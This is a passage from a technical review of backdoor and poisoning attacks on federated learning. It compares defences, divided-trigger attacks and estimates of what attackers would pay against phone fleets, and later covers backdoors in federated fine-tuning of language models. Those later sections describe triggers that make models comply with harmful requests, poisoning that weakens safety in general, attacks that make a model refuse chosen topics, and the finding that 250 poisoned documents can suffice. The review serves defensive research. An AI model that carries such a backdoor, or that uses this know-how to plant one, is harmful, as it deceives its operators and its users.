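The robust learning rate also sharply reduced main-task accuracy. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without attackers, accuracy was 27.9 per cent with this defence, compared with 74.8 per cent for plain averaging, 73.3 for norm clipping and 68.2 for Krum. They list these figures among the FEMNIST results, but the figures are probably for CIFAR-10, because FoolsGold scored 10.2 per cent, about what guessing would give with CIFAR-10's ten classes rather than FEMNIST's 62. Accuracy fell far less in the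 IBA paper's CIFAR-10 tests, so the damage may depend heavily on the settings.

Some defences appeared to help the attacker. The fixed trigger reached 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 with no defence, but 81.0 with RFA, 82.6 with the trimmed mean and 86.5 with FoolsGold. It also faded sooner, within 20 to 70 rounds instead of 263. A higher server learning rate has the same two effects. Dao and colleagues fixed that rate at 0.1 only for defences "that involve a server learning rate", so the other defences may have taken larger steps, and comparing these results with plain averaging may not be fair.

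BackFed tested model replacement on Reddit posts and tweets, with 10 per cent of clients malicious. The attack success rate stayed above 95 per cent during 200 rounds of attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. BackFed reports no defence for these tests, so they confirm that text backdoors last but not that they survive clipping. None of the BackFed tables shows how much results varied between repeated runs, so small differences between two defences may be due to chance.

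FLPoison, another benchmark from 2025, covers backdoors along with attacks that lower accuracy for everyone. Dao and colleagues report that BackFed runs a CIFAR-10 round with 100 sampled clients more than seven times faster than FLPoison, which makes it quicker to test every attack against every defence.

### Filters under the same conditions

Dao and colleagues tested filters separately and measured how many malicious updates each one caught. One filter, BackdoorIndicator, trains the global model on an extra task with unrelated data and uses the model's performance on that task to detect backdoored updates. All figures below are percentages, and ASR is for CIFAR-10.

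| Filter | Caught, CIFAR-10 fixed trigger | Caught, FEMNIST fixed trigger | ASR, fixed trigger | ASR, A3FL | ASR, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 26.3 | 12.2 | 60.5 | 100.0 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 42.7 | 81.6 | 17.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 69.4 | 84.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 93.7 | 68.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 |

They call Multi-Krum the best detector, but they gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. It discarded exactly that many, which is why it raised no false alarms in rounds without attackers. A real server would not have this information. Even with it, Multi-Krum caught only 26.3 per cent of fixed-trigger updates on FEMNIST and 2.1 per cent of edge-case ones, while DeepSight caught 93.7 and 56.7 per cent.

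Some of the paper's claims do not match its tables. It states that Multi-Krum pushed the edge-case attack below 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the table gives 35.4 per cent. It also states that A3FL and IBA reduced every filter's detection to near-random or ineffective levels. In the table, Multi-Krum still caught more than 80 per cent of both attacks' updates, and BackdoorIndicator caught 93.5 per cent of A3FL's updates and kept A3FL's ASR to 17.2 per cent.

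BackdoorIndicator caught so many malicious updates because it rejected almost every update. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1 per cent of honest updates. On CIFAR-10, only 4.1 per cent of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15 per cent of all updates were malicious, so random rejection would have done better. Because FLAME rejected honest updates at a higher rate than malicious ones, it increased the attackers' share of the updates that remained, which may partly explain why ASR was higher with FLAME than without it.

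### Is an optimised trigger a backdoor?

IBA scored 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 against all four filters in the table, including two that removed most of its updates. To explain this, Dao and colleagues report that with optimised triggers, ASR on CIFAR-10 reached up to 60 per cent before the attacker had begun to poison the model, because the altered pictures were already acting as adversarial examples.

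BackdoorIndicator's results support this. It caught 99.3 per cent of IBA's updates, so only about two of roughly 300 would have reached the model, yet IBA's ASR was still 100 per cent. By the same estimate, about 20 of A3FL's updates got through, but its ASR was only 17.2 per cent. Krum also cut A3FL's ASR to 31.9 per cent and left IBA's at 100. A3FL therefore seems to depend on poisoning the model, while IBA largely does not. However, BackdoorIndicator rejected so many honest updates that the model can hardly have changed, which gave IBA's pattern generator an almost fixed target.

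To find out how much of a score comes from poisoning, an experimenter could test the same trigger $\delta$ on a second model, trained in the same way but without attackers:

$$\text{planted effect} = \text{ASR}(w_{\text{attacked}}, \delta) - \text{ASR}(w_{\text{clean}}, \delta)$$

If IBA scores 100 per cent on the attacked model and 60 per cent on the clean one, the planted effect is 40 points. If the fixed trigger scored 2 per cent on a clean model and 58.2 per cent on the attacked one, its planted effect would be about 56 points, more than IBA's. The subtraction puts IBA at a slight disadvantage, because ASR cannot rise above 100 per cent, but it separates the effect of the planted backdoor from the effect the trigger has on a clean model. BackFed's tables do not include this comparison.

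Lifespan has the same weakness. A pattern that fools the model 60 per cent of the time without any poisoning is already above the usual 50 per cent threshold. If it still worked as honest training changed the model, it could be credited with a long lifespan even if the attacker had never sent a malicious update.

Some evidence still supports counting these attacks as backdoors. Poisoning raised ASR on CIFAR-10 from at most 60 per cent to 100 per cent, and it may let the attacker use a fainter pattern. Zhang, Jia and colleagues fit A3FL's trigger to the global model, which brings it close to an adversarial example, yet the attack's ASR fell sharply when a filter removed its updates.

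Filtering updates can at best give the operator the model that honest clients would have trained without the attacker. If the trigger works on that model too, filtering cannot stop the attack, and the operator needs a model that resists altered inputs. An attacker with such a trigger needs only a copy of the model and does not have to take part in training.

### Dividing the trigger among clients

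The BackFed tests also challenged an older result about attackers who work together. In 2020, Xie, Huang and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA. It divides the trigger into pieces, and each malicious client poisons its data with only one piece. The trigger might be four short bars in the corner of a picture, one for each of four clients. When the model is in use, the attacker includes all four bars in the picture. The researchers reported that DBA worked better, lasted longer and was harder to detect than an attack by one client that trains on the whole trigger.

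The divided trigger did worse than the whole trigger in the BackFed tests, which used equal numbers of clients for each. Its ASR was 37.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2 for the whole trigger, and 0.2 per cent on FEMNIST, compared with 65.2. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random sampling. The original experiments put all the attackers in the same rounds, and when Dao's group did the same, ASR rose and the backdoor lasted longer.

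*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, November 2026) identified a more basic problem with the original DBA comparison. That comparison tested four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, against one attacker with the whole trigger. It kept the total number of trigger pixels the same, but four attackers send more malicious updates than one. DBA's advantage could therefore have come from the extra attackers, from dividing the trigger, or from both.

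Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of attacks by cooperating clients and found none that compared a divided trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers. Twelve of the 19 did not measure how the backdoor held up when only honest clients trained the model. They also examined 15 papers that use DBA to test other attacks and defences, including FLAME and DeepSight. Four of these did not report how many clients ran DBA, and eight did not specify whether those clients joined by chance or by design.

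### Separating extra attackers from divided triggers

To separate the two effects, Lian and colleagues ran 875 training experiments, most of which compared the following groups:

- one attacker with the whole trigger;
- four attackers, each with the whole trigger;
- four attackers, each with a different piece;
- four attackers, each with two of the four pieces, so that their pieces overlap.

Comparing one attacker with four that each use the whole trigger shows the effect of adding attackers. The second comparison is between those four and another four that each use one piece of the trigger. Both groups send the same number of malicious updates and poison the same number of examples, so this comparison shows the effect of dividing the trigger.

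In the main tests, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, so a single attacker took part about 20 times and four attackers about 80 times in total. Another 100 rounds of honest training followed. The table shows average ASR over five runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and no defence. In the compact layout, which follows the original DBA, the four bars are close together in the top-left corner.

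| Attackers and trigger | Layout | End of attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | Compact | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four, whole trigger | Compact | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, one piece each | Compact | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| Four, two pieces each | Compact | 88.4% | 56.6% |
| Four, whole trigger | One bar in each corner | 85.7% | 55.5% |
| Four, one piece each | One bar in each corner | 92.7% | 72.1% |

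Adding attackers made by far the largest difference to ASR. Across all the datasets, networks and schedules on which Lian and colleagues tested this, it raised average ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, and ASR rose in every run. The largest increase came from using 14 attackers instead of one. Dividing the trigger changed ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both groups had equally well-tuned training.

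They also repeated DBA's single-shot schedule on CIFAR-10, in which each attacker in turn sends one scaled update. After 100 rounds of honest training, the divided trigger's ASR was still 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had sent a single update, which matches the original claim. But the ASR of four attackers using the whole trigger was 22.8 points higher than that single attacker's, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. The original advantage came from sending four malicious updates, whether one attacker or four sent them.

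These results cast doubt on the BackFed explanation for DBA's weakness. On CIFAR-10, the divided trigger finished the attack only 0.6 points behind the whole one with random sampling and 0.4 points ahead when all four attackers joined every round, so taking part together made little difference. Training time mattered more on small networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the divided trigger was 53.8 points behind when malicious clients made two passes over their data in each round, but slightly ahead when they made six. Too little local training might also explain why DBA failed completely on FEMNIST in the BackFed tests, which used a small network.

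### Where the pieces go

Whether dividing the trigger helped depended on where its pieces were placed. Moving the bars from the compact layout to the four corners of the picture hardly affected attackers who used the whole trigger, but it raised the divided trigger's ASR after honest training from 43.6 to 72.1 per cent. Lian and colleagues found the same pattern with another network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and, to a lesser extent, on German traffic signs.

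The group does not know why the corners help, because moving the pieces there changes both the distance between them and their position in the picture, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. The corners also did not help in tests on small networks for digits and clothing, where the divided trigger was about 63 points behind at the end of the attack. Those tests used only two passes of local training, and the group did not repeat them with more. They added the corner tests after seeing the main results and treat them as exploratory.

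Dividing the trigger also changed what the model learned. None of the models needed all four pieces. For models trained on separate pieces, the median ASR of the best single piece was 86 per cent of the ASR for the whole trigger, compared with 19 per cent for models trained on the whole trigger. If the whole trigger worked on 80 per cent of pictures, the best piece alone would work on about 69 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

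The attacker plants several small backdoors, and could use one bar of the trigger when all four would be too noticeable. A defence that suppresses the whole trigger might still leave one of its bars working. None of the 15 papers that used DBA as a test had checked for this.

On CIFAR-10, a single attacker who used Neurotoxin did 8.3 points worse than one who trained normally at the end of the attack, and 3.8 points worse after 100 honest rounds. Lian and colleagues warn that their adaptation may be weaker than the original code, but the result still adds to the doubt about whether Neurotoxin makes backdoors last longer under other researchers' settings.

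### Defences against whole and divided triggers

Lian and colleagues also tested whether dividing the trigger helps the attacker get past a defence. The table lists the ASR (in per cent) at the end of the attack, first for four attackers with the whole trigger and then for four with one piece each. The pieces were in the compact layout, and the server again sampled clients at random.

| Defence | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
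|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 / 36.0 | 94.4 / 40.6 | 87.0 / 86.4 |
| Clipping with noise | 0.4 / 0.1 | 66.2 / 2.2 | 71.5 / 60.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 9.4 / 3.0 |
| FLAME | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.7 / 0.8 | 27.7 / 8.8 |
| FLTrust | 0.2 / 0.2 | 2.7 / 2.5 | 20.6 / 6.6 |

Dividing the trigger did not help the attackers in any of these tests. On CIFAR-10, the filters accepted malicious updates about as often with a divided trigger as with a whole one, or slightly less often.

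The results for clipping with noise bear directly on the 2019 dispute. The server clipped updates to the typical length of an honest one and, on CIFAR-10, added as much noise as it could without losing more than a point of accuracy. This stopped the backdoor almost completely on handwritten digits, much as Sun and colleagues had found. On the harder tasks, clothing and photographs, the whole trigger still worked about two-thirds of the time or more, even with only 4 per cent of clients malicious. Adding ten times as much noise on CIFAR-10 would have lowered accuracy by 16.1 points.

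The filters did much better here than in the BackFed tests. FLAME accepted 21.8 per cent of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5 per cent for fixed triggers in BackFed, and Multi-Krum held ASR below 10 per cent even though it was not given the number of attackers. Both groups used ResNet-18, 100 clients and 10 clients per round. But in the tests by Lian and colleagues, malicious clients made six passes over their data and honest ones only two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to recognise. The attackers had chosen six passes to raise ASR when there was no defence, and they did not try to hide. The low ASRs therefore do not show that the filters would stop an attacker who adapts to them.

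Lian and colleagues also found an error in their own code. Their first version passed the running averages of the batch-normalisation layers through the defences, and every FLAME run with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 broke down within eight rounds. Correcting this lowered ASR under Multi-Krum and raised it under FLTrust, which went from accepting about 26 per cent of malicious updates to about 60 per cent. Few papers mention how their code handles these averages, although it changed how strong these two standard defences appeared.

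Finally, they tried to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models after training using 100 clean pictures. Training further on these pictures, with or without first pruning part of the network, left the backdoors almost intact. Fenaux and colleagues had used a different fine-tuning method and far more clean pictures. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, worked better but reduced accuracy by between 5.6 and 9.6 points. In the compact layout on ResNet-18, it reduced ASR to 20.9 per cent for the whole trigger and 11.7 per cent for the divided one. With the bars in the corners, ASR after repair was 35.4 per cent for the whole trigger and 58.4 per cent for the divided one. No repaired model stopped responding to the whole trigger while still responding to a piece of it on at least half of pictures.

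## What an attacker could do against a deployed system

In many of the experiments described so far, the attacker controlled between 1 and 20 per cent of a few hundred simulated clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares are unrealistic for products that run on phones. Some attack papers assume that the attacker controls 25 per cent of clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean about 250 million phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, and one of them, Peter Kairouz, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that reported success with norm clipping.

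### Realistic attackers and their costs

Shejwalkar and colleagues sort attackers by what they can change, what they know about the model and whether they adapt during training. They consider two of the eight resulting combinations practical. In one, the attacker poisons the data on its devices before training starts and never sees the model. In the other, the attacker breaks into the devices, reads the global model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and returns any update it likes.

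They rule out the rest mainly because only selected phones receive the current model. An attacker who sees it regularly must already control many devices, and would have no reason to limit the attack to poisoning data. A3FL uses a combination they rule out, since its clients read the model and then train normally on poisoned pictures.

By one estimate, an attacker could realistically compromise at most about 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. These figures are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of hijacked phones.

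To reach even these shares, an attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent a network of hijacked devices, or exploit a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's malware scanner and SafetyNet, a service that checks devices for tampering, and would need engineers to update the malicious code whenever the operator changed the training task. *Back to the Drawing Board* points out that people with these skills could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a double-digit share, but would probably control the server too.

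An attacker may not need to spend much on hardware. In a system with ten million devices, controlling 0.01 per cent would take 1,000 phones, which would cost $25,000 at $25 each. Controlling one per cent would cost $2.5 million. For the smaller attack, the main obstacle is keeping the altered phones enrolled and undetected.

### Simple defences against a different attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, but did not test backdoors. They consider untargeted poisoning harder to carry out than a backdoor attack and argue that it matters more to operators because it affects every user and can go unnoticed. An operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may not know that it would have reached 85 without the attack.

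They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round. At the shares of malicious clients they call realistic, the model still learned under plain averaging, which contradicts earlier claims that one malicious client could stop it from learning. But their figures for the damage are inconsistent. In the introduction, data poisoning lowers accuracy on handwriting by 2 points and model poisoning by 10, while in the results section the figures are about 5 and 2. A share of 0.01 per cent is also hard to simulate at this scale, since it amounts to 3.4 clients out of 34,000 or a tenth of a client out of 1,000.

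The realistic attacks lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point when the defence was norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues then ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients sending malicious updates. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 percentage points with norm clipping.

They nevertheless favour norm clipping because it needs only about as much computation as averaging. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients, the largest number they give for production systems. Norm clipping also did not reduce accuracy on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data when there was no attacker, whereas Krum reduced it from 86.6 to 46.9 per cent. Limiting how much data each client can contribute, which also takes little computation, made data poisoning almost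 harmless.

These results do not show that norm clipping stops backdoors. In an appendix, *Back to the Drawing Board* acknowledges that an attacker can use simple mislabelled data to insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, citing the 2020 edge-case attacks. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on every input has to overcome the training of nearly every honest client, but that training does much less to counteract a backdoor on rare inputs.

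The estimates of how many clients an attacker could control apply to backdoors, but in some simulations a small share of clients or updates has been enough to plant one. The eight simulated Reddit users who backdoored the undefended text model in 2018 were 0.01 per cent of clients, and the edge-case attacker that took part least often supplied about one update in 1,000.

### Ten million phones

Suppose the ten-million-phone system described by Sun and colleagues samples 1,000 phones per round, the top of the range they give, and clips every update to length $M$. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the phones will have about ten sampled in each round. An attacker who controls 1,000 phones will have one sampled about every ten rounds, and that phone's clipped update will move the average by at most $M/1{,}000$.

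More generally, let $f$ be the malicious share of clients and $n$ the number sampled per round. On average, $fn$ malicious clients take part, and each can move the average by $M/n$. Over $T$ rounds, the most they can be expected to move the model is therefore

$$T \times fn \times \frac{M}{n} = fTM$$

The number of clients sampled per round cancels out of the formula, because sampling more clients makes each malicious update smaller but also makes malicious clients appear more often. The table applies the formula to 1,000 rounds, assuming that all malicious updates push the same way and that honest training doesn't undo any of the movement. The last row is a group of five hospitals, one of which is dishonest.

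| System | Malicious clients | Share | Malicious updates per round | Maximum movement in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million phones | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.1 $M$ |
| Ten million phones | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $M$ |
| Ten million phones | 100,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 $M$ |
| Five hospitals | 1 | 20% | 1 | 200 $M$ |

A3FL succeeded under clipping with one malicious client out of 100 over 100 rounds, enough to move the model by about $M$ in total. An attacker with 0.1 per cent of the phones could match that in 1,000 rounds, but one with 0.01 per cent would need 10,000. Honest clients would also have longer to undo the change. The comparison is rough because the movement a backdoor needs depends on the model and the trigger, but it shows why results with 10 or 20 per cent of clients malicious are weak evidence about attacks on phones.

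Rare participation also hampers attacks such as Neurotoxin and 3DFed, which need frequent access to the global model. Each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds. An attacker with 1,000 phones could pool the information they receive, but would still have no phone taking part in about nine out of ten rounds.

An attacker can improve these odds if the server selects only phones that are idle and charging. If honest phones are available for six hours a day and the attacker keeps its phones idle and plugged in all day, the attacker's share of the available phones is about four times its share of all phones. An operator can prevent this by limiting how often each device takes part, unless the attacker can easily enrol the same device under new identities.

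### A few hospitals or banks

Shejwalkar and colleagues use the term cross-silo for federated learning among 2 to 100 organisations, all of which take part in every round. With five members, one dishonest hospital can move the average by up to $M/5$ in every round, 200 times as far as one phone can move it in the example above.

They argue that model poisoning is nevertheless impractical here. The members have professionally maintained software, so an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there throughout training. The members are also bound by contract, so one that cheated would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. They also tested data poisoning by customers of up to 50 organisations and found no effect on accuracy, even with plain averaging, but this test did not cover backdoors either.

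By this argument, an attack is less likely, but a dishonest member or a successful intruder could still do as much damage. The members' main advantage over the operator of a phone-based system is that they know each other, can inspect their own data and can agree to audits.

Filtering is difficult in very small groups. Krum's condition, $2m + 2 < n$, means a group needs at least five members to tolerate one attacker. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a smaller group, apparently of four. The backdoor did not show in the model's ordinary error, but Krum reduced its attack success rate (ASR) about tenfold on average over five runs. A filter can therefore help even where its guarantee does not apply, but stopping one attack does not ensure that it will stop others.

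### Protections in use

Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that federated products at the time used only plain averaging, citing Google's keyboard Gboard, Apple's speech recognition and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank. Google has since reported that it also protects Gboard with secure aggregation and differential privacy (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*).

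*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes models that predict the next word, suggest longer completions and reorder candidate words as the user types. A training round succeeds only if a minimum number of clients take part. The training method, DP-FTRL, gives a privacy guarantee without assuming that the server samples clients uniformly at random. The system can't ensure uniform sampling because it depends on which phones are available.

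Google adopted differential privacy and secure aggregation to protect users' privacy, but both also affect an attacker. Differential privacy involves clipping updates and adding noise, which can limit an attack, although its formal guarantee offers little protection against 1,000 cooperating phones. Secure aggregation rules out most filters because it hides individual updates from the server.

Device checks such as SafetyNet make model poisoning harder, because a phone that passes is less likely to run altered training code. But they cannot detect false sentences that someone types into an unaltered phone.

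In its white paper, Google also expects trusted execution environments to play a larger role. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. In principle, a server could use one to filter individual updates without letting its operator read them, which would ease the conflict between filtering and secure aggregation.

The attacks described so far were all research experiments, so they do not show that anyone has planted a backdoor in a live federated product. A lack of known cases would not prove that these systems are safe, because ordinary tests miss backdoors and an operator that uses secure aggregation has no individual updates to examine afterwards. Even if users reported a strange output, the operator might struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

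### Fine-tuning language models together

Since 2025, researchers have also tested backdoors in federated fine-tuning, in which several clients adapt an existing large language model to their own tasks. The participants are often organisations with private documents, so simulations tend to have about ten clients, and one malicious client makes up about 10 per cent of the total.

Clients usually train only a small addition to the model. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as the mainstream method. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

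$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000. Clients and the server exchange only these two matrices, so an attacker can change fewer parameters, but the experiments show that enough remain for a backdoor.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune three models of about 7 billion parameters. Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, and up to four were malicious. In one test, the attacker wanted Llama 2 to give negative answers whenever a trigger appeared. Across five types of trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 44 to 92 per cent with plain averaging, 49 to 88 with the FLAME defence and 53 to 94 with the FreqFed defence.

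FLAME caught at most 31 per cent of the malicious updates in this test and rejected at least 40 per cent of the honest ones. Like FoolsGold, the method proposed in *FedGraph* relies on malicious clients' updates being more alike than honest clients' updates. It links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and rejects those outside the main group. It caught 95.5 per cent of malicious updates and rejected only 2.3 per cent of honest ones.

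The comparison favours this method because the attackers did not try to make their updates differ from each other. Contrary to the paper's claim that the method consistently reduces ASR below 10 per cent, ASR was between 29 and 50 per cent when the attacker wanted the model to misjudge the tone of film reviews. But the model made that mistake about as often without the trigger, so little of that ASR was due to a backdoor.

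Other results also need to be compared with the model's behaviour without the trigger. In the jailbreak tests, where the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, Llama 2 under plain averaging complied with 43 to 57 per cent of requests with the trigger and 40 to 47 per cent without it, so the attack had mostly weakened the model's safety in general. The models in these tests also predicted ordinary text badly. A working language model usually has a perplexity in the tens or less, and lower is better. These models had a perplexity of 353 with the new method and over 100,000 with the others.

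Chen and colleagues also tried differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 3$. It reduced ASR to zero, but the noise made the model produce meaningless strings of characters.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that make a model less safe in general, without a trigger. When 20 per cent of clients trained on harmful conversations, the share of answers that an automated judge rated safe fell from 76 to 21 per cent in one test with Llama 3.1. When 30 per cent of clients were malicious, the share was 15 per cent under plain averaging, 21 per cent under Multi-Krum and 18 per cent under FLAME. A classifier trained in advance on labelled malicious updates raised the share to 77 per cent, but it may not recognise an attack unlike its training examples. An operator could find this kind of damage with an ordinary safety test.

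A narrower attack is harder to detect. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attacker who controls 1 to 20 per cent of clients and trains the model to refuse requests on chosen topics. The topic acts as the trigger. The model's general safety scores stayed high and tended to fall only when the attacker controlled 20 per cent of clients, so a test for harmful answers would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

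### Poisoned data without malicious clients

The cost estimates for phones assume that the attacker has to take over clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers an attacker who controls none. The attacker publishes poisoned examples online, which honest organisations download and add to their training data. This is plausible for language models because developers often train them on conversations and instructions collected by other people.

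The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned on question answering with ten clients, 100 rounds and a LoRA rank of 4. The two triggers were the ordinary word "Firstly" and a set of meaningless letter pairs. When 10 per cent of all training examples were poisoned and spread across the clients, the attack success rate was between 93 and 99.5 per cent. With only 2 per cent poisoned, it still exceeded 70 per cent.

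How the poison was spread across clients mattered as much as the amount. In another test, a tenth of the examples on each affected client were poisoned. ASR was below 1 per cent with one affected client out of ten (1 per cent of all data, if clients held equal amounts) and above 60 per cent with four (4 per cent of all data). Half as much poison as in the four-client case did at least as well when spread evenly over every client, because averaging weakens a change made by one client but not a change made by all of them.

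In the paper's results, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Once most clients did, they failed, like other filters that rely on the majority being clean. These results are more favourable than the paper's abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Organisations can instead check the data before training, which phone operators cannot do for their users.

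### Why 250 poisoned documents are enough in centralised training

A widely reported result on centralised training makes backdoors seem even easier to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

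With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

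250 malicious phones might not be enough to backdoor a keyboard, because a federated server may never select a particular phone. In a system with ten million phones that samples 1,000 per round, those 250 would together send about 25 updates in 1,000 rounds. In centralised training, the developer runs through the whole dataset, so the model learns from every poisoned document.

The server also clips each client's update to limit its total size, so a phone with 250 poisoned documents can move the average no further than a phone with one. Centralised training usually has no such limit on each document or contributor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. A client can take many such steps on its own copy of the model, but the server then clips the combined result and averages it with the other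 updates.

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean text hardly weakened the attack, but in the phone example, doubling the number of honest devices roughly halves the malicious share $f$, and therefore the maximum distance $fTM$ that a fixed number of attackers can move the model. This limit doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds, so only experiments could establish how many malicious phones a backdoor needs.

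Federated fine-tuning on shared public data is closer to centralised training. If most clients download the same poisoned examples, clients train the model on them in every round, and the attacker does not depend on the server selecting any particular client.
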